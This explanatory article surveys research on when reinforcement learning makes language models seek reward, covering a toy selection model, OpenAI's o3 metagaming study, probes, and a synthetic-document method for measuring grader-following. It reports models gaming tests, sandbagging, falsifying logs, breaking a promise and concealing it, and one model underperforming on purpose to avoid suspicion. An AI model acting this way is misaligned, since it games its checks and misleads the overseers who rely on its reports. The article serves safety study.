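Turner has since withdrawn the argument about timing, because it doesn't apply to language models. Their pretraining text discusses reward, graders and reinforcement learning, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start of reinforcement learning. If those thoughts lead to high scores, training will strengthen them by the same mechanism that strengthens reaching for trash. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that both chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal.

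Some critics go further and deny that restricting his thesis to model-free methods protects it. Suppose each episode offers an agent two new slot machines, and the agent can see what each one pays. REINFORCE favours a policy that tries both machines and then stays with the one that has paid better. This policy contains a small learning procedure that chooses actions by the reward they bring, even though a model-free method produced it. The critics grant that the outcome depends on the details, and that a planning algorithm can also produce an agent that doesn't optimise reward.

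People also disagree about what counts as evidence. Turner points out that when current models hack rewards, they almost always find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program, rather than interfere with the reward signal. Anthropic calls such interference reward tampering and compares it to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. Turner notes that when Anthropic's researchers tried to lead Claude towards reward tampering step by step, the model rewrote its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

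That result is evidence against tampering but only weak evidence about reward-seeking in the wider sense. The o3 checkpoint that answered 4 when the user wanted an odd number did not alter any reward function, but it still chose its answer based on what it predicted a grader would favor. Turner acknowledges that researchers lack a reliable way to test whether a model acted because it expected reward. Some of his critics argue that the distinction between tampering and wider reward-seeking makes little practical difference, since a model that does whatever raises its test score is hard to trust even if it would never overwrite the score.

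Cotra expects reward-seeking, but in the appendices to her essay on Cold Takes she describes experiments that could change her mind. For example, researchers would take a model that can demonstrably recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would approach purple ones instead. Many such results, in different domains, would probably move her views a lot. The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin that had earned it all its reward, comes fairly close. But nobody had first shown that the agent could recognise coins, and because the coin's position was fixed in training, it could earn the reward without learning to.

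Both sides can therefore accept that reward-seeking is possible and that the definition of reinforcement learning does not guarantee it. The remaining task is to work out which conditions favour it.

### A toy model of selection

*Physics of RL*, an early 2026 post by a co-author of Schoen and colleagues' 2025 anti-scheming study, uses a simple mathematical model to try to explain when reward-seeking should emerge in training. It starts from the idea that reinforcement learning makes a pattern of reasoning more common if the pattern tends to accompany high reward. Reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in training, though the author grants that it might never develop, however long training lasts, because an AI model could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation.

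The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. With probability *p* the system reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, and otherwise it relies on local habits, which are ways of doing well in one environment that may not help in another. Let *s* be the average reward for attempts of the first kind and *l* the average for the second. The expected reward is

*J* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*

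The difference *s* − *l* is the *skill gap*. Training does not adjust *p* directly. It adjusts an underlying number *z*, which can take any value, and a sigmoid function converts *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

To see how training changes *z*, take the derivative in two steps. Raising *p* by a small amount changes *J* by *s* − *l* times that amount. Raising *z* by a small amount changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

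d*J*/d*z* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*)

The last factor is positive when reward-seeking earns more reward than the habits do. The factor *p* makes the gradient tiny when reward-seeking is rare, because training has few examples of it to reinforce. With *p* = 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.2, the gradient is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.0002.

Meanwhile the system gets better at both kinds of attempt. The model gives *s* and *l* their own underlying numbers, *u* and *v*, and the same sigmoid converts them into rewards between 0 and 1. The gradients are

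d*J*/d*u* = *p* · *s*(1 − *s*)  and  d*J*/d*v* = (1 − *p*) · *l*(1 − *l*)

Each skill therefore improves in proportion to how often the system uses it. Each gradient is also multiplied by a constant called a *learnability*, which sets how quickly that quantity responds to training. Only the ratios between learnabilities affect the final outcome, so the learnability of *z* can be set to 1.

Suppose that *s* is fixed at 0.7 for simplicity, *l* starts at 0.5, and the habits have a learnability of 0.01, so they respond slowly. In the first unit of training, *v* still rises by about 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, more than ten times as much as *z*. After about 360 units, the habits also earn 0.7. Reward-seeking earned more for most of that time, but it was too rare to benefit much, and *p* rose only from 0.001 to about 0.00104. Further improvement in the habits makes *p* fall.

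*Physics of RL* describes two ways reward-seeking can win in a single environment. It can start with a positive skill gap that the habits are slow to close, or it can start level or behind and improve quickly enough to overtake them. The second way is difficult when reward-seeking is rare. If both kinds of attempt earn the same reward and *p* is 0.001, the habits get 999 times as much practice, so the reward-seeking skill needs 999 times their learnability just to keep pace.

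### What a hundred environments change

*Transfer* is the extent to which training in one environment changes the system's behaviour in another. The model assumes that these effects add up. If *N* environments are alike and each passes on a fraction *c* of its effect to every other, the effective learnability of a quantity is its original learnability times

1 + (*N* − 1)*c*

If training uses 100 environments like the one above, and the tendency to reason about reward transfers fully between them (*c* = 1) but the habits don't transfer at all, then every environment pushes the same *z*. It initially changes by 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 per unit of training, while the habits in each environment still improve at 0.0025. Reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts after about 55 units, when the habits earn only about 0.53.

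| Environments | First change in *z* | First change in *v* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | The habits catch up while *p* is about 0.00104 |
| 100, only reward-seeking transfers | 0.02 | 0.0025 | *p* reaches 0.5 while the habits earn about 0.53 |
| 100, both transfer fully | 0.02 | 0.25 | The habits catch up while *p* is about 0.00104 |

In the last case, training runs a hundred times faster but ends in the same place. Variety helps reward-seeking only because reward-seeking transfers between environments better than the habits do. The result also holds if the total amount of training stays the same. If the 100 environments split the training that the single environment had before, *z* would change as fast as it did there, while each set of habits would improve a hundredth as fast.

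The post defines *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. In the worked example, where *p* starts at 0.001, about 30 environments are enough for *p* to reach one half before the habits catch up. If *p* starts at 0.0001, about 300 are needed. Reward-seeking that is ten times rarer at the start therefore needs about ten times as many environments, which gives a straight line on log-log axes. *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight line of this kind and calls it a toy scaling law. Weaker transfer shifts the line. With *c* = 0.1 for reward-seeking and *p* again starting at 0.001, the critical diversity rises from about 30 to about 290.

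The skill of reward-seeking can transfer too. A system that learns in one coding task to work out what the tests check may be able to do the same in the next. With 100 environments and full transfer of this skill, reward-seeking needs to be only about 10 times as learnable as the habits to keep pace with them, instead of 999 times. Varied environments can then favour reward-seeking even when it has no initial advantage.

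Real environments differ, so the author also simulated collections of up to 10,000 varied environments. Each environment was a point in space, and transfer between any two depended on their distance. Starting skills and learnabilities varied at random. The same kind of relationship appeared in three arrangements of the points, provided that reward-seeking earned more on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. The author rescaled the arrangements so that their critical diversities matched at one starting value of *p*. The slopes of the lines can therefore be compared, but the numbers of environments mean little.

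A Redwood Research essay makes a similar argument without the mathematics. Several sets of motives could produce maximally successful behaviour in training. One is a single goal that applies everywhere, and another is a *kludge*, a patchwork of narrower motives that together do as well. The single goal may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more circumstances. The essay suggests why a system might seek reward for its own sake. A schemer, which seeks reward as part of a longer plan, also needs reasoning that makes it stop when seeking reward no longer serves that plan. If it never uses that reasoning in training, the reasoning may atrophy, leaving a system that just seeks reward.

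### Objections to the toy model

The conclusion depends heavily on what the model leaves out. One reader of *Physics of RL* commented that the model should account for the resources each kind of skill requires. If reward-seeking relies on a local skill the system must learn anyway, reasoning about reward adds extra work, and improving the local skill directly would be more efficient. But if one general skill can replace hundreds of local ones, training would favour reward-seeking even more strongly than the model predicts.

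Variety can have the opposite effect if reasoning about reward lowers the score. If it lowers the score by *k*, the gradient becomes *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l* − *k*). When *s* − *l* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.3, the last factor is −0.1, and a hundred environments push *z* down a hundred times as hard as one does.

The same reader considered and rejected "generalises across environments" as the definition of reward-seeking, because arithmetic also generalises well. This matters for the prediction too, because careful reading, debugging and checking one's work all transfer between coding tasks without any thought about the grader. If skills like these make up most of the model's "local habits", the case in which both kinds of attempt transfer fully may be closer to the truth than the one in which the habits don't transfer at all. More varied training could then produce a generally competent agent with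 no particular interest in reward.

It is also uncertain how easily a system would learn to seek reward. According to another comment, thinking about reward might lead a system to try effective strategies that it would otherwise miss, but motives tied to a particular task may make the best strategies for that task easier to notice and learn. For example, an agent that cares about correct dates might think of testing 29 February sooner than one that cares about its score.

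The author acknowledges that real attempts do not divide neatly into two kinds and that the effects of different environments may not simply add up. The model also assumes that better local habits do not help reward-seeking attempts. This is unlikely, because an agent that works out what the tests check still has to write the code. If those habits did help, the skill gap would close more slowly and reward-seeking would win more easily. The author warns that "we shouldn't take this particular toy model too seriously" in its details, and values it mainly for suggesting hypotheses and quantities to measure.

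The author thinks measuring those quantities in existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult because so much changes at once, and proposes starting instead with small language models and environments where reasoning about reward is known to help. Researchers would first fine-tune a model to reason this way some of the time, then train it on one environment to see whether larger skill gaps make reward-seeking spread faster. They would also check how much the reasoning and the skills carry over to new environments. They would then train on several environments at once to see whether a weaker initial tendency is enough when there is more variety.

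Some evidence suggests that transfer differs between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to hack their rewards through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. These results suggest that the same varied training could affect two models quite differently, though they don't measure the transfer of reasoning about reward, since hacking can come from habit.

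### Knowledge of the grader

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether it is in training. A model that doesn't know about graders cannot reason about them, so *p* is effectively zero however much reward such reasoning would bring. A model that recognises a training task can think about the grader more often and predict its verdicts better, which raises both *p* and *s*. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect more situationally aware models to discover reward-seeking more readily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. They did not test this by varying awareness while keeping training the same. They measured a rise in reward-seeking over o3's training run, but a single run cannot separate the effects of awareness, variety and the amount of training.

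Whether training produces a reward-seeker also depends on how easily the model can infer what the grader rewards. Suppose local habits earn a reward of 0.7, while acting on a guess about the grader earns 0.9 if the guess is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. If the model guesses correctly with probability *q*, reward-seeking earns 0.4 + 0.5*q* on average, which exceeds 0.7 only when *q* is above 0.6. Højmark and colleagues chose coding tasks for their experiments partly because these often contain clear cues about grading, such as unit tests, which should make reward-seeking especially useful.

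*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests how models use such cues in a small experiment that gives a model both direct instructions and hints about what earns reward. According to Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, the model leaned more towards the hints and away from the instructions as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on. Its response to cues about the grader therefore changed during training, but the experiment does not show whether clearer cues in the training tasks caused the change. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without the clearer cues.

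The post also describes the model reasoning at great length, in almost any interaction, about what an environment was "really about". It considered what the researchers wanted it to think they wanted, and so on through several levels. This makes it hard to tell from the reasoning alone whether the model sought reward for its own sake or for some further purpose.

### Motives acquired before reinforcement learning

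A language model has already trained on a vast amount of text, and usually on example answers, before reinforcement learning starts. Geodesic uses another toy model to study how the motives a model has at that point affect the outcome of reinforcement learning. The group emphasises "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can affect which solution it ends up with.

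When two strategies earn the same reward, training can still favor the one that starts out more common, because it receives more reinforcement. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug for the user's sake in 20% of attempts, produces the same fix to satisfy the grader in 10%, and fails in the other 70%. Successful attempts earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the average reward is 0.3. If each strategy has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, the gradient for each score is the strategy's probability times its reward minus the average reward. The gradient is 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 for helping the user and 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07 for satisfying the grader. After one step of size 1, helping the user is about 2.15 times as common as satisfying the grader, up from 2 times.

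If the agent had started with the two percentages reversed, the same training would have favoured reward-seeking. Pretraining text could create such a head start. Turner suggests that models may learn from this text that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and then seek reward themselves because they take themselves to be clever AI systems. This is a conjecture about where the initial *p* comes from. The toy models show that a head start can matter, but they don't measure how large it is in any real model.

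### Penalties on long reasoning

Developers sometimes subtract reward for long chains of reasoning. *Physics of RL* explicitly ignores these penalties when it assumes that reward-seeking always does well in training. Thinking about the grader makes the reasoning longer, and if the model loses more reward for the added length than it gains from that thinking, training makes reward-seeking rarer.

A length penalty works against reward-seeking only while the model has to write out its reasoning. Redwood Research notes that an agent pursuing the return on each action, a close relative of reward, would not need to reason explicitly every time, because it could store most of the results as habits that still serve its goal. The penalty might therefore shorten the reasoning without removing the reward-seeking. To test this, researchers would have to train matched models with and without the penalty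 and compare both how their behaviour responds to new beliefs about the grader and how often they mention it.

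## How reward-seeking is measured in trained models

A coding agent trying to fix bugs and one trying to satisfy its grader submit the same patches as long as the grader rewards real fixes, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. A single answer is ambiguous even when the grader is faulty. An agent that treats 1900 as a leap year to pass a bad test may be seeking reward, or it may believe the user wants the tests to pass.

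To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the model would have done if it had believed something different about the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how much a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences causally affect its behaviour. Researchers have also looked for less direct evidence in models' written reasoning and internal activity.

### What models write about their graders

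Many language models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI used these texts to trace how metagaming developed in o3. The deployed model's chain of thought sometimes included remarks that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved. The researchers looked for the source of these remarks in a stretch of reinforcement learning that trained o3's capabilities before any safety training.

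During that stretch, the share of alignment evaluation responses that mentioned being in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. On capability evaluations, which were hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation, according to an automated monitor that read the chains of thought. More recent training runs have shown a similar rise.

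The transcripts include examples of this reasoning. In one evaluation, a late checkpoint was instructed not to use code for its intermediate calculations. It considered using code anyway, considered whether anyone could know, and complied after concluding that people could see what it had run. It might not have complied if it had concluded that nobody could check. In another evaluation, it faced an impossible software task and considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

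Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming. In the Log Falsification evaluation, a model has readings that exceed a required limit and can falsify them to avoid penalties. Metagaming in this evaluation increased steadily over training, while reasoning length stayed about the same.

Incentives affected how evaluation awareness changed over training. In one evaluation, the model reads that a score above some threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose. Several measures of evaluation awareness rose significantly over training in this version, but not when the researchers changed the instructions so that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

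The model's vocabulary also changed, which makes this evidence harder to collect. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to oversight outside the scenario. The model used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation, and in five of the alignment evaluations it used that word more often than "OpenAI". The researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review, and a monitor searching for "grader" would have missed them.

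More metagaming did not necessarily mean more misbehaviour. In one evaluation, the model fills in a private survey that will affect its later powers, then has to give a copy to a safety board that refuses upgrades to models that seem too power-seeking. The model reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. OpenAI found no sign of a malicious persona in the reasoning and very little successful reward hacking over this part of training. It also found that the chain of thought often did not show why the model had misbehaved.

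### What changes by the time of release

The researchers then compared the late checkpoint with the deployed o3, which had also gone through alignment training. The table shows the share of responses that contained metagaming.

| Evaluation | Late checkpoint | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging questions | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

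Misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% on the sandbagging questions and fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in Log Falsification. The drop in Log Falsification could mean that alignment training taught the model to report the readings honestly for the right reasons, or that it taught the model to satisfy the grader without writing about it. In either case, the reports would be honest and the chain of thought would not mention grading, so reading the chain of thought cannot show which one the model learned.

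Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two figures come from different models, and the first counts conversations while the second counts turns. Both include only cases that a monitor had flagged, so they leave out any it missed.

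Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues gave two o3 checkpoints a set of evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model did what the grader would reward without writing about the grader, though some of these actions could have had another cause.

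Some actions suggest more directly that a model is targeting its evaluation. Højmark and colleagues describe a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Højmark and colleagues also describe an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning explicitly that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither case shows how the model would have behaved with different beliefs about the grader.

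### Objections to the evidence from reasoning

Critics of the metagaming study object to its definition because whether a thought about grading lies outside a scenario depends on what the scenario's author intended. For example, thinking about how a program will be checked is metagaming if the person who requested it wanted the model to think only about the program, but not if they wanted the model to consider the checking too. The model has to guess which they wanted, and that guess already involves reasoning about the author.

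One of the study's transcripts illustrates the difficulty. In a question from a dataset on situational awareness, the model had to say whether a piece of text was part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. It is hard to see how a model could answer without thinking about who wrote the question and why. The study's defenders accept that the concept is loose, and say they included the transcript to show that such reasoning is too complicated to label as aligned or misaligned. OpenAI also states that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

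Critics also object that a model that pursued reward everywhere would waste much of its time looking for graders that do not exist, yet people find these models useful for open-ended work such as discussing how to design a program. Some users report almost no cheating in such work, while others say that models often cheat in ordinary coding. The critics suggest that models behave differently in *graded episodes*, meaning tasks that look as though they will be scored, than in conversations with a person.

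The idea that giving models a numerical score encourages them to exploit its flaws is still a hypothesis, supported mainly by informal observations. One critic found that models given a score tended to exploit flaws in it, but produced something closer to the intended result when the same criteria appeared only as guidance. Others think that long runs without human contact matter more than having a score. Many automated tasks have both features, so a test would need to vary them separately, for instance by giving a model the same project with and without a score, and with and without regular human feedback.

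The critics also distinguish habits learned through reward from flexible pursuit of reward. A model may keep using a stock phrase that once pleased a grader even after a user says they dislike it. If the model were pursuing the user's approval, it would drop the phrase once it understood this. The growing preference for hints about reward in Schoen's toy environment looks more like flexible pursuit.

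### Signs of grader awareness inside the network

A model's reasoning about a grader may be detectable in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on these numbers to recognise whether the model is representing a particular concept. They can also *steer* the model by changing its activations to strengthen or weaken that concept, then see whether its behaviour changes.

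Højmark and colleagues summarise results of both kinds from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that read activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training.

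A model can be aware of its grader without trying to please it. Højmark and colleagues describe these findings as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

The steering result is stronger than the other two because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. However, the reward may have fallen because the model stopped pursuing the grader's approval, or because it lost information it needed for the task, since a test file often helps explain what the user wants.

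### Changing what a model believes

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs about a grader is to state the new belief in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that choice. In another, a model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Both answers look aligned, but the first is explicitly reward-seeking. (The researchers selected these examples by hand.)

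They instead used *synthetic document finetuning*, which implants a belief through further training. The researchers first describe a fictional world in which some claim is true. A language model extracts facts from the description and writes thousands of documents based on them, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The model under study then trains on these documents by predicting the next piece of text, as in pretraining. Afterwards it should act as though the claim were true, even when the claim isn't in the prompt.

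Most of the claims concerned minor points of Python style. One feature was whether a program builds a list with a *comprehension*, a compact one-line expression, or with a *for-loop* that adds the items one by one. One document, written as a screencast script, claimed that solutions with comprehensions passed 96% of code quality checks. The other two features were the use of single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors itself or stops as soon as something goes wrong. None of these choices is correct in general, so a shift from one to the other has little to do with the model's skill.

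The documents describe only what someone rewards or prefers, never how AI models behave, because a model might simply copy any behaviour they described.

### Why one implanted belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns from the documents that the grader rewards comprehensions and then starts to use more of them. It could be seeking reward, or it could have inferred that users like comprehensions too, which Højmark and colleagues call *belief transfer*. Thousands of documents about comprehensions might also simply make them more salient to the model.

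Belief transfer confounded the researchers' early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want it to comply with EU law and started writing comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities changed their behavior by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the size of the change whom a model was trying to please.

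The researchers set the grader's preferences against users' preferences in two copies of the same model. They give one copy text saying that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and they give the other copy text saying the reverse. Both texts cover both styles, so greater familiarity with one style should not make the copies differ. The table shows the expected results for three idealised models.

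| Original model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Always follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Uses comprehensions 70% of the time out of habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Let *G* be the grader, *D* the opposing authority, *f* a style and ¬*f* its opposite. *R*(*G*<sub>*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) is the rate at which a copy uses *f* after learning that the grader prefers it and the other authority does not. The gap is

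*R*(*G*<sub>*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) − *R*(*G*<sub>¬*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>*f*</sub>)

A difference in percentage points can be misleading when one rate is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. The researchers therefore mainly report the difference in log-odds,

Δ<sub>*f*</sub> = logit *R*(*G*<sub>*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) − logit *R*(*G*<sub>¬*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>*f*</sub>)

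where logit *R* is the natural logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*). A change from 50% to 60% is worth about 0.4 on this scale, while a change from 89% to 99% is worth about 2.5, because it raises the odds from 8 to 1 to 99 to 1. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% would give infinite values. To avoid them, the researchers add one imaginary response with the style and one without it, so a style that never appears in 300 responses gets a rate of 1 in 302.

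The researchers compared four authorities: an OpenAI grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which they included as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Each authority's preference had about 4,600 documents containing some 10 million tokens (short pieces of text). They kept these amounts equal so that no authority had an advantage from volume alone.

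### Models trained to please a known authority

To find out whether the gap reveals whom a model tries to please, the researchers built three models for which they knew the answer. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and put it in workspaces where the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had conflicting preferences. They told it to act for one of these authorities and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that authority appeared to be its own goal, and trained a copy on the results.

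On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of the three models served. For example, the model trained to please graders favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points on comprehensions. That model and the one trained to please OpenAI's leadership also favoured the right authority on the other three coding evaluations.

The model trained to please users instead leaned slightly towards the grader on those three evaluations when the grader and users disagreed. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and earlier versions of the user-pleasing model often fell back on ranking OpenAI's policies above users' requests. They add that this model had learned its goal least well. When asked directly whom it served, it named users in 82% of answers, whereas the other two models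 named their own authorities in 99% and 94%.

Their own behavioural data fit this last explanation less well. In new workspaces like those used in training, the user-pleasing model acted for users in 72% of cases, while the other two acted for their authorities in 67% and 70%, though each model had only 54 cases. The user-pleasing model's training may not have carried over to the coding evaluations, or the measurement may have been wrong there. Compared with the original model, its gap had moved towards users on all four evaluations, so the method at least detected the direction of the change.

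The finetuning also changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure. After finetuning on the documents, the three models acted for their own authority in only 37% to 46% of cases in the workspaces, although they still favoured it about three times as often as either alternative. Comparing two versions of a model is therefore more reliable than relying on the absolute size of a gap, because any bias in the documents affects both versions and is less likely to explain a difference between them.

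### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities training of o3. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions, making 144 in all. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations, the four they had used before and ten that combined a small programming task with an alignment conflict, such as an opportunity to disable a monitor. For all 14, they scored only the style of the code.

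The average gap in the grader's favour over the evaluations grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

The researchers used their sampled responses to estimate the probability that the late gap was larger than the early one. For the average gap, this probability rounded to 1.000 in every comparison with the grader. Results for individual evaluations varied more. The table shows the four original evaluations.

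| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

On the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader gave a probability above 0.95. The researchers added these evaluations because they expected ambiguous scenarios to make models think more about grading, so the average does not represent ordinary programming. The rise was clear on the short tasks but uncertain on the agentic exercises, where the model works with files and tools.

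These probabilities account for chance variation in the sampled responses but not for differences between finetuning runs, since the researchers finetuned only one copy for each setting. As a check, they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and the final rate of comprehensions varied only between 82% and 86%. However, any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their contents, so results from independent sets might have varied more.

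### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint might have scored higher because it recalled the documents more often. On the ten added evaluations, among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning, about 1% mentioned the documents at the early checkpoint and about 11% at the late one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that correctly recalled what an authority preferred. The average gap still appeared to grow, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison with the grader. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each added evaluation, and none on several, so the result depends on a small and unusual sample.

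They also compared responses of similar length, and the gap was still larger at later checkpoints. The gap also grew when they measured it in percentage points, so the log-odds scale had not created the trend. All four checkpoints could accurately answer direct questions about the documents. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, by about the same amount for every authority.

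One largely untested explanation is that a checkpoint with more programming knowledge might associate code more closely with graders than with users or company leaders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by putting the grader in conflict with PEP 8, the official style guide for Python, but have not run the experiment. The rise on the alignment scenarios makes the explanation less likely, although those scenarios also required the model to write code.

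### Honesty that depends on the grader

The same method can test more important behaviour than the use of quotation marks. In *Broken Promises Coding*, a model can only finish its task with a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. To get those rights, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then keep the promise and fail, or break it and complete the task.

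One set of documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
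| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it noticeably more dishonest. But learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep nearly all its promises, even though its leadership now wanted the task completed. This difference would make sense if the checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint, possibly because both drew attention to honesty.

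In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint understood what its developers wanted but chose what it thought would score well. It recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that the grader probably ran unit tests, which would fail unless it used the tool. It promised not to use the tool, used it anyway and did not tell the user.

The researchers found the same pattern in Log Falsification, where the model chose whether to report false numbers. The checkpoints' beliefs about the grader made a small difference early in training and a large one later. Both evaluations closely resembled the situations in the documents, so the model did not have to generalize its new beliefs very far.

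### Models trained to hack

Another test is whether models that hack their rewards show a larger gap, as they should if they have learned to satisfy graders in general and not just a single trick. Højmark and colleagues tested two reward hackers that Redwood Research had trained independently, one from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5. Both were trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and learned to edit the test files.

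On short Python tasks, the average gap on comprehensions between the grader and the other three authorities rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This agrees with Redwood's earlier impression that the gpt-oss model had internalized its training more and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the larger gap suggests that training had taught more than how to edit tests.

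The researchers also checked that the finetuning had not removed the hacking by giving the models coding tasks with an extra test that no honest solution could pass. After finetuning, the gpt-oss hacker got past the extra test in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for the ordinary model after the same finetuning. It mostly added a special case to its solution and rarely edited the test file, so it was still hacking but used a different method.

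These results suggest that the gap could serve as a warning during training. If a model starts to side with the grader much more strongly than before, the grader may be rewarding something the model recognises as unintended. Højmark and colleagues have not yet tested this, and training directly against the warning might teach a model to evade it.

### When the implanted belief does not surface

A model may be able to recall what the documents claim and still not use it during a task. The o3 checkpoints recalled the claims accurately when asked directly, but their recall during tasks was often low. In Broken Promises Coding, Kimi K2.5 almost never used the error-handling style from the documents, and only about 1% of its responses mentioned what the documents had taught it about that style. If a model does not recall the claims during a task, the two copies behave alike and the gap is close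 to zero, whatever the model's attitude to graders.

A small gap is weak evidence that a model is not reward-seeking. The researchers needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked reliably, so someone testing an unfamiliar model might not know whether a null result came from the model or the set-up. A large gap is also limited evidence, because it shows only how the model ranks the authorities in the experiment. A model might follow the grader over users but follow OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour over both.

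All the evidence that reward-seeking grows over training with this method comes from one run of one family of models. Most of the tasks were short and simple, and recall may be less reliable in more complex work, such as a research project that takes days. The results also do not answer the critics' question about ordinary use. Since reward-seeking can vary with context, a large gap on coding tasks does not show how the same model behaves in conversation.

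More capable models could notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would act on it. The researchers searched all the responses in their study for signs that a model doubted what the documents had taught it, and found no clear cases.

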